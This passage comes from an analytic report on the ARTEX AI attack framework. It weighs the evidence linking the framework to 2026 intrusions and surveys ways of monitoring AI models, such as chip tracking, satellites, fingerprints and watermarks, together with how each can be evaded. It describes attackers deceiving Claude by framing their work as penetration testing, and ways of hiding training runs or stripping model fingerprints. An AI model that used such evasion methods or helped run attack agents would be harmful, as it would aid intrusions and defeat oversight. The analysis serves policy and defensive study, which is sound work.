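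Artex was almost certainly released in July 2026, though accounts differ. The FBI and Microsoft both give that month, and Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*, a Vietnamese article, gives 26 July. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives August, which may come from confusing the release with the first known attacks, dated to August by the FBI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* gives the summer of 2025, which looks like a simple error.

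The developer uses the name Autumn-27, and the Wall Street Journal identified him as a Chinese security engineer. On 8 October he condemned the misuse and denied responsibility for it. He withdrew the code the same day, according to the FBI, but others had already copied it. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the security company Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants in late November. The Chinese security company ThreatBook has claimed ownership of ARTEX and sells a commercial version, though Microsoft does not connect the company with any attack.

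The FBI also cites a count by the security company Censys of more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed to the internet. A console is the web page from which an operator controls the agents, and anyone scanning the internet can find one that its owner has not protected. The count can't be read as the number of hackers, because one installation can have several consoles and Censys added that some were probably in the hands of legitimate researchers. Kiến Thức reports that on 4 November Censys had found consoles on 1,465 machines but thought they belonged to only about 815 separate installations. At the same ratio, 1,600 consoles would mean about 890 installations. About half of the 1,465 machines were in the United States, but people can rent servers in other countries, so this is weak evidence of where the operators live. The true total could still be higher, because a careful operator would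 not expose the console.

### How many organisations did one stolen credential reach?

The most widely quoted number about ARTEX comes from an October attack on ConnectWise, an American software company. Its Cloud Backup program copies customers' data from Microsoft 365, and each customer has to give the program broad access to its tenant, its own area in Microsoft's cloud. The attackers obtained one of the program's credentials, which let them sign in as the program wherever it had access.

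The FBI's alert says this compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft's post of 21 October as saying the attackers used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in" to that many tenants. It adds that CyberScoop quoted Microsoft the same day as writing "to reach", so Microsoft may have changed its text after publication. The FBI's alert cites one source for both the tenant figure and the claim that some intrusions took under three hours. The three-hour figure is Microsoft's, so the FBI was probably repeating Microsoft's tenant figure in stronger words rather than reporting its own count.

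"Enabled access" could be true in the narrow sense that the credential would have worked in all those tenants, but it does not show that the attackers got into them, and Microsoft wrote that most of the targeting had failed. The best independent figures come from the security company Huntress. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) reports that Huntress first confirmed unauthorised access to 162 tenants, then found nearly 1,000 with sign-in attempts from the attackers' address, more than 300 of them successful. If the same share of all 2,250 attempts succeeded, the attackers entered roughly 700 tenants. Huntress mostly monitors small and medium-sized companies, so its share may not be typical. Microsoft also noted that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean anyone took data.

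Microsoft also gives a speed of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, which would have covered 2,250 tenants in 47 seconds. But Huntress recorded the sign-ins a few seconds apart over two hours and 21 minutes, which fits 2,250 attempts at one every 3.8 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* gives 2,900 per minute as the peak of a separate run of password guessing on 11 October, in which all of the more than 151,000 attempts failed. Microsoft's figure therefore seems to describe the failed password guessing rather than the sign-ins Huntress recorded.

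Huntress thought the sign-ins came from an automated script working through a list of targets. A script like that does not need a language model, but an agent may have written or started it, so this does not contradict Microsoft's account of ARTEX. Still, speed alone is poor evidence of AI, because ordinary programs have guessed passwords quickly for decades.

### Which groups used it

On 25 November Microsoft listed six groups that had added ARTEX to their tools: Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Storm-0940 and Storm-3358. It introduced them as "both state-sponsored and financially motivated" but did not say which were which. Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for groups based in China, "Sleet" for groups tied to North Korea and "Storm" for groups it is still investigating. It describes Storm-0940 as aligned with the Chinese state.

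Infosecurity Magazine lists Storm-3358 among the "Chinese-nexus" groups in an article about state hackers. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) describes the group as financially motivated and, citing the technology news site The Register, as operating from Cambodia. This agrees with Kiến Thức's summary of an earlier Microsoft report, from 6 November, on the group's attacks on financial institutions. Nobody has published evidence that Storm-3358 works for a government. "Chinese-nexus" may refer only to its members' language or nationality.

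The companies' attributions differ in what they claim and how firmly.

| Target | Attributed to | By | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise and its customers | Storm-0940 | Microsoft | An assessment; ConnectWise writes that it "appears" so |
| More than 200 organisations | VAPOR PANDA, a group linked to China | CrowdStrike | Named as the group's campaign |
| South Korean financial firms | An unnamed suspect | CrowdStrike | "Likely" based in China |
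| Financial firms, mainly in South-East Asia | Storm-3358 | Microsoft | Named, and believed to be in Cambodia |
| Owners of accounts with AI suppliers | Several groups | Amazon | "Chinese-nexus" |

ConnectWise's agreement adds little to Microsoft's finding, because ConnectWise relied partly on intelligence Microsoft had shared. It is also unclear whether the first two rows describe the same people, because VAPOR PANDA is CrowdStrike's own name and Microsoft knows of no other company's name for Storm-0940. Adding up the victims in both rows might therefore count some twice.

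CrowdStrike's figure of 200 has the same weakness as the 2,250. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) notes that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine of the organizations. The attacks in South Korea, which the FBI calls financially motivated, did more proven damage. The FBI reports that the attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people.

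### Agents that reported on themselves

CrowdStrike and Amazon each found evidence of which models the attackers were using, though Microsoft warned that no single supplier's logs can show everything ARTEX does. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) identifies DeepSeek and a second commercial model. Tom's Hardware reports that the suspect in the South Korean attacks allegedly combined ARTEX with Claude Code.

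Amazon collected its evidence by setting up decoy servers that imitated services for sending requests to popular language models, according to Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*. ARTEX agents sent requests to these decoys between 3 October and 5 November. Agents have to send a model a record of what they have done so far before it can suggest the next step, so the requests contained details of the attackers' campaigns.

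These records are among the best public evidence that attackers used AI in real operations, because the agents wrote them while working, for a reader they took to be a model, and not to impress customers or frighten governments. They are weaker evidence of who was responsible, because an agent needs to know its target but not its operator's name or employer. Amazon's attribution, "Chinese-nexus", is correspondingly vague.

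Suppliers may struggle to identify attackers. In the largest campaign, according to Greig, the attackers stole keys to other people's accounts with AI companies and used those accounts to pay for the search for more keys. A supplier that looked up the account behind a malicious request would find one of the victims.

### The breaches at American agencies

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had most likely used ARTEX in several recent breaches of American government networks. The affected systems included the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which holds records for police forces; a system used by the CIA and other spy agencies; and systems at the Agriculture Department. The Times' sources were mostly unnamed officials.

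Officials were more confident about some breaches than others. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that they were "quite confident" about the system used by the CIA. For the FBI and the Agriculture Department, Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026) reports only that some officials and experts thought the same kind of hackers were likely responsible. Her headline, like many others, does not reflect this difference in confidence.

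The headlines also make the first breach seem more serious than the evidence supports. Analysts used the unclassified system to study public information. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* cites an American official who told the Associated Press that the breach involved no classified information. TechRadar nevertheless wrote that three spy agencies had suffered "cyberattacks and data theft". According to LB.ua's *NYT* (2026), it is not known how much the hackers took or whether they got data from every system.

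Officials have published little of the evidence for China's involvement, though press accounts mention some of it. Newsbomb's *Στο στόχαστρο CIA και FBI από Κινέζους χάκερς* reports that one of the main early signs in the CIA case was the use of ARTEX. Anyone could download ARTEX, as with EternalBlue after its leak, and by November North Korean spies and criminals in Cambodia were using it too. Suppose an analyst thinks it 50% likely that Chinese state hackers carried out an intrusion, and then finds traces of ARTEX. If those hackers used ARTEX in 30% of their intrusions and everyone else used it in 15% of theirs, the probability rises to 67%, but if everyone used it equally often, the probability stays at 50%.

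LB.ua mentions two other signs, the hackers' working hours and the kinds of network they chose. Spies and ordinary criminals want different things, so an interest in intelligence analysis suggests that a state is involved. Working hours are weaker evidence because China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore and several other places, and an AI agent can keep working while its operator sleeps, though the operator may still give it new goals during office hours.

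SpyCloud, a Texas security company, also gave the Times its research on a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. A server like that could contain the agents' goals and records, so it may be the strongest evidence in the case, unless officials have better evidence from intercepted messages. Officials grew more confident between November and December, which suggests they had learned something new.

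The FBI's alert of 13 November did not link ARTEX to these breaches or blame China for them. That omission is weak evidence against the link, since the first of the breaches became public only later that month and the FBI rarely discusses open investigations. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) reports an FBI official as saying that ARTEX did not appear to be connected with a series of failures that November, including banking outages and problems with the NSA's internal network.

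The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* includes a denial from the Chinese embassy, which said that China "cracks down on hacking activities" and objected to disinformation spread for political purposes. The denial hardly changes how likely the accusation is to be true, because China routinely denies such accusations and would have reason to deny this one either way. President Trump responded, "We spy on China, they spy on us", a general remark that neither confirms nor disputes the report.

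Officials told the Times that AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. If so, ARTEX changed the result. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that specialists found so many simultaneous intrusions unusual. But ARTEX mostly tries known flaws that the victims have not fixed, and Chinese hackers were already doing this on a large scale without language models. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes QScan, a scanning system that a group of contractors ran from 2018 until June 2026. Its targets included NASA and the US Senate, and the company behind it worked for China's Ministry of State Security and the PLA. The US Justice Department seized its domains in August.

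The best test would compare how long the same kind of group took to go from first scan to control of a system before and after adopting ARTEX. Microsoft's under-three-hour cases cover only attacks after adoption, and they may be the fastest examples.

### Iran and the French supermarkets

Even good evidence of an AI-run attack may not identify the model. Lee describes an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, in which up to eight agents worked for four days and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli company Dream analysed the attackers' framework in detail but could not determine which model they had used.

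In October, hackers tampered with refrigeration at about 700 supermarkets and the public blood bank in France, and food spoiled. In a speech on 12 November at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the attack, without qualification, "That was a Chinese model." He called "the Iranians using a Chinese model" probably the worst of all worlds. The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model* quotes the speech, in which he put the number of stores at 150.

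He made two claims, and the one about Iran has much better evidence. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard three days earlier. 世界新聞網's *美財長指法國超市冰箱遇駭用中國AI模型 揭「最糟糕組合」* reports that the Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, named a unit of the Guard called Shahid Kaveh and opened an investigation into its head and two deputies. She cited the hackers' use of Persian and internet addresses that led to devices in Iran. Someone could fake both, but a prosecutor who opens a case has to expect a court to examine the evidence. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, denied the accusation and wrote that France was blaming others for its own failures.

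The French statements in these reports do not mention an AI model. The hackers reached the refrigerators through a web page that lets contractors adjust temperatures remotely, started defrost cycles that did not stop, and turned off the alarms. A person could do all of this by hand, so the damage is not evidence that AI was used. Yin (2026), in *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, quotes a Chinese professor who objected that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with reasons to defend Chinese models, but the objection is correct.

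Bessent receives intelligence briefings and may have seen evidence that he could not share. He also had a policy to promote. In July he had threatened Chinese model makers with sanctions, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). He was also about to discuss AI with a Chinese vice-premier in Shenzhen. In the same speech he called Chinese models dangerous because they lack "guardrails". The FBI says more narrowly that DeepSeek's Flash models showed no observable guardrails when attackers presented their work as penetration testing. GTG-1002 deceived Claude with much the same story, though Anthropic eventually noticed and closed the accounts.

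The claim that Iran used a Chinese model is plausible but unproven. Such models are cheap, capable and free to download. French investigators could confirm the claim if they obtained one of the attackers' computers or a record of their agents' requests. A Chinese supplier might also have logs, but Lee writes that Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their models. If the hackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have no logs.

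## What can be monitored when a capability can be copied

If Iranian hackers did run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer cannot take the model back. Most proposals for international agreements on AI would monitor chips and data centres. This monitoring can show who is able to train a frontier model, but it shows much less about who has a copy of one.

### The argument about copying

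The argument that nobody can reliably monitor possession has four steps:

1. Copying a model costs little and leaves the original in place.
2. Running a copy does not require a distinctive facility.
3. Outsiders therefore miss some holders, and a count of the known ones is only a lower bound.
4. A holder that agrees to give up a model cannot easily prove that it has deleted every copy.

Copying a model is easy for anyone who already has the file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up about one terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send that in about 13 minutes, and a pocket-sized drive can hold it. Stealing the file may be much harder, but if someone copied Claude's weights, Anthropic would still have all of them, so nothing would be missing from its stock as it would be after a theft of plutonium.

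A copy also needs little equipment. Eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each have 1,128 gigabytes between them, so the whole model fits on one server, with some room for the text it is working on. Training takes vastly more. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed in practice, the training takes

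5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds,

or about 145 days. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. For prices, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000. The table applies these figures to both tasks, although chips with 141 gigabytes cost somewhat more than ordinary H100s.

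| | Training the model | Running one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 8 |
| Cost of the chips | About $3 billion | About $250,000 |
| Power | About 130 megawatts | About 10 kilowatts |
| American homes using as much power | About 120,000 | About 10 |

A satellite can see the first of these sites, but the second could be in the back room of a dentist's office.

How far a count of known holders falls short of the total depends on what share of holders investigators discover. If they know of five holders and usually discover half of all holders, the best estimate of the total is ten. If they usually discover only one in ten, the best estimate is 50. Investigators probably discover nearly all holders of nuclear weapons, but nobody knows what share of the holders of AI models they discover.

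Deletion is also hard to prove, because a copy of the model could be stored anywhere. An inspector can check a single machine by filling its memory with random numbers and asking for them back. If the machine returns all of them, it had no room left for the model. But this test cannot detect a copy on a drive kept elsewhere. Inspectors in South Africa could balance the uranium accounts because uranium cannot be copied, but nobody can account for a file this way. A holder could convincingly show that no copies remained only if inspectors had monitored every machine with the model, and all the data leaving those machines, from the day training ended.

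### How much the objections change

A holder may have too few chips to do much with a copy. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information could help detect AI systems that escape human control, a cybersecurity director says that running a frontier-capable system takes at least 8 to 16 chips. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word, the director puts the number at 72 or more. This is one person's estimate, and serving many users quickly takes more chips than just running the model. Even 72 H100s would draw less than 100 kilowatts and cost a little over $2 million.

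A shortage of chips limits mass use of a model much more than it limits a patient group of spies. The British testers who ran Mythos against a simulated company allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. A server that processed 2,000 tokens a second would need about 14 hours for one such attempt, so it could attack 30 organisations, the number that GTG-1002 targeted with Claude, in about 17 days. The same server could not run a chatbot for a large country.

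Open models lag behind the best closed ones by four to seven months, by most estimates, so a thief who stole a frontier model today might have only that long before everyone else could download something similar. This makes theft less valuable, but it makes counting holders even harder, because the number of possible holders jumps when a comparable open model appears. An old model also keeps its abilities. If it could break into a poorly defended network in April, it can still do so in December unless the network's owner has improved the defences, just as EternalBlue kept working on computers without Microsoft's update.

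Skill is a more serious obstacle, at least for now, because someone has to set up the model and notice when it is wrong. Free software handles much of the setup for published models, whereas someone who steals a closed model's weights might not get the code that runs them. But tools that replace skill can also be copied, and others had copied ARTEX before its developer withdrew it.

The strongest objection is that a supplier can record everything a customer asks its model to do, while a warhead leaves no record of its owner's plans. But the supplier's records, like those that exposed GTG-1002, cover only what runs on its own machines.

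The argument about copying is therefore very strong for open-weight models and much weaker for a model that exists only in a few well-guarded data centres. Scher and Thiergart conclude that strong security for a model's weights may be the only chance to monitor how people use it, and that chance is gone for the models DeepSeek has published.

### Which technologies states have managed to control

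Even if nobody could copy a model, governments would struggle to agree on limits. In *Dual Use Deception*, published in *International Organization*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why arms control succeeds for some technologies and fails for others. They consider how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. They also consider how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would see.

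| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements face few technical obstacles | Warships and tanks: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

Rockets show how the first property can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked for inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s most long-range missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

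In the 1970s and 1980s, the superpowers tried three times to restrict anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. Inspections might have settled the question, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk" because the American military and economy depended so heavily on space.

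Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart too, since a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it for bombs. But an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or its car industry, so governments have been willing to let inspectors in.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the worst category, which they call the "dead zone". The purpose of an AI system may be apparent only from its inner workings, and states will not want to reveal those workings if the same software runs their weapons, banks and hospitals. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to face "insurmountable challenges".

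Their historical evidence is good but limited. They examined 24 technologies in 29 periods, and only five of these cases fall in the dead zone. The one clear agreement among those five, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious problems with verification. They also left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, partly because states have little to gain from limiting them. Much of military AI is this kind of technology, so their forecast goes beyond the cases they studied. Politics also matters. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, although its inspectors could easily recognize a missile.

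A limit on the size of training runs would spare inspectors from having to tell civilian models from military ones. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, whatever the model was for. But inspectors would still have to enter data centres where both countries do secret work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

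### What monitors could watch

The table lists six things that governments or other outsiders could monitor. It uses the seven claims introduced at the start: inputs, access, possession, a working system, a successful test, use in an operation, and a changed result.

| What to watch | Claims it bears on | How to evade it | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, by satellite and power use | 1 | Use small or disguised sites | Yes, for large sites |
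| Chip sales and locations | 1 | Smuggle chips or rent them abroad | Export controls do; a complete register does not |
| Inspections | 1 and 3; 4 and 5 with access to code | Keep chips or copies elsewhere | Mostly voluntary tests of models |
| Suppliers' access records | 2 and 6 | Use stolen accounts or run a copy | Yes, but suppliers control them |
| Model fingerprints | 3, sometimes 6 | Retrain the model or hide its output | In research and limited use |
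| Incident reports | 6, sometimes 7 | Leave few traces; victims may also stay silent | Partly |

Scher and Thiergart estimated how soon governments could introduce many such methods. They rated a method's feasibility "high" if they knew of no major technological obstacle, and "medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They rated chip registers, satellite surveillance, informants and financial tracking "high", and estimated that governments could introduce each in less than a year. These estimates assume political determination like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Scher and Thiergart call very optimistic. They also say they have low confidence in most of the estimates. Two years later there is still no international register of chips, which suggests that the main obstacle to the simplest methods is political.

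### Finding data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The best clue is the cooling equipment. The research group Epoch AI has used satellite pictures, building permits and company documents to locate sites containing about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI searched only for large sites, and a government with spies and access to electricity records could find more.

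A state that wanted to hide a training run could divide it among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. Each would need about 6 megawatts, too little to stand out. A determined state could afford to divide the work even if doing so raised the cost by 30%. The state could also disguise a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that 100,000 chips under the sea could in theory train a model, but that the constant repairs would be extremely difficult. A mine would be easier to use, and an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier still, since deliveries and staff would attract no attention.

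Technical progress also makes training runs easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year, and that new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If both trends continue, the power needed to train an equally good model falls by a factor of 4.8 a year. The 130-megawatt run would need about 27 megawatts after one year and less than 6 after two, which is too little for satellites to detect reliably. Meanwhile, the developers with the most chips would be training better models at sites that satellites can see. Satellites are therefore reasonably good for monitoring the frontier, but they do little to stop others from reaching the capabilities it had two years earlier.

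Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that electricity use alone also cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study measures how often monitoring it would raise false alarms. Training the open language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

### Tracking chips

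Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. More than 80% of the electricity used by data centres goes to work other than AI, so inspectors would visit many buildings unnecessarily. The supply of advanced chips passes through very few companies, and a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible at present. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three companies make the special memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

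Chips that have already left the factory are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China in general and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Most of these are probably doing ordinary work, but even 100,000 could run 12,500 copies of the model in the example.

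A chip could also report its own location. A server with a known position sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. However, anyone who extracts the key can use it to sign replies from a different machine. Scher and Thiergart rated the method "high" and expected it to take two to four years, mainly because they doubted that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a state.

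Checking where chips are could expose smuggling, but it would not reveal when a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia to train a model, because those chips are where they are supposed to be.

Meters built into chips could count the operations the chips perform. Ansari rates these meters as still needing research, and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be in enough chips. Meanwhile, he writes, the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on the computing figures that developers report.

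None of this would stop a holder from running a copy. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, among the strictest proposals, would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the limit works well against training. But their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory is enough to hold a copy of the trillion-weight model. The agreement deliberately lets people keep using existing models.

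### Inspectors, sensors and staff

An inspector at a declared data centre could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with a register and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart point to a precedent in the nuclear treaty START, which let inspectors continuously monitor what went in and out of certain sites. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data travelling in and out of a group of AI chips, so that inspectors could later check it against the work the owner had declared. The design is so far only an outline, and the device would not identify a particular model.

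Inspectors who found a model's weights could not tell from the weights alone what the model can do. Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for interpreting a model's inner workings are not mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors would have to test the model, and if it failed to show an ability in a test, that would be only weak evidence that it lacked the ability.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, combines several of these ideas. It describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. A cheat would have to defeat all six at once. The technical layers need much more research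 before they can resist a determined state, but whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which excludes a single server running a stolen model.

People are probably the best source of information about a small hidden project, but a small project also involves fewer people who could report it. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is more than 99% with 500 employees but less than 10% with ten. It is also easier to select a small team for loyalty.

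### Suppliers' records

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between the chips. Ansari rates this as usable today. But each company sees only its own customers, and someone who wants to avoid attention can divide the work among several companies, give a false name or use stolen accounts, as ARTEX operators did.

Software can also predict from these records whether a customer is training a model. Ansari cites research in which such a classifier was right 95% of the time, across ten types of model, when nobody was trying to evade it. Even this accuracy would produce many false alarms. If ten of a company's 1,000 large customers were secretly training a banned model, software that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag nine or ten guilty customers and about 50 innocent ones. Only about one alarm in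 six would be correct.

A customer who knows about the software can also try to fool it. Training usually keeps chips busier than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which training uses 40% of the chips' capacity and answering questions uses 20%. The customer could slow training to 20% to match, but it would then take twice as long or twice as many chips, which a state might accept.

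### Model fingerprints

A fingerprint is a feature that lets investigators recognise a particular model. The simplest is a short code calculated from the whole file. Two identical files always give the same code, so investigators can use it to prove that a seized drive contains an exact copy. But the code no longer matches if the holder changes a single weight.

Developers can also hide a fingerprint in a model's behaviour by training it to give odd answers to a few secret questions. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each answer, it would match all three answers to a set of three questions about once in a billion attempts. A match would be strong evidence that someone was running that model or one closely related to it. But investigators need to be able to question the model, and they can't if a spy agency keeps its copy on an isolated machine. Further training may also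 remove the odd answers.

Another method marks the text that a model writes. Software secretly divides the vocabulary into two halves and makes the model slightly prefer words from one of them. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the preferred half, and 140 would be extremely unlikely by chance. This works for a supplier that runs the software itself, but someone with their own copy of the weights can run the model without it. The mark is also harder to add to computer code, which allows less choice of words.

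Fingerprints are therefore more useful after an attack than for finding unknown holders. If French investigators recovered the requests and answers of an agent that attacked the supermarkets, a fingerprint might show whether the agent used a Chinese model, but not who typed the instructions. A style similar to a known model's is much weaker evidence, because one model can acquire another's style through distillation.

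### Reporting incidents

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states that cannot verify limits on a technology should try to agree on how to use it. For example, an agreement might ban attacks on hospitals or blood banks, whatever software the attacker used. Other states would then have to determine what happened and who did it, but they would not need to count copies of the software.

This depends on good incident reports, and the existing ones are patchy. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the model in the training example used 50 times that many. But a developer can report only incidents it knows about, and the developer of an open-weight model may learn of an attack from the news.

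Reports would be more useful if they separated what investigators observed from what they inferred, and if victims preserved the evidence. Others could check whether an attacker used AI if a report named the model, explained how investigators had identified it and included records like those from Amazon's decoy servers.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that under such an agreement, other states can respond only after the damage is done. They think this may be tolerable because it avoids some of the worst problems of inspection. It probably is tolerable when the damage is spoiled food in 700 supermarkets, but it would be much harder to accept for a model that could help someone make a new biological weapon, because even one use might do too much harm.
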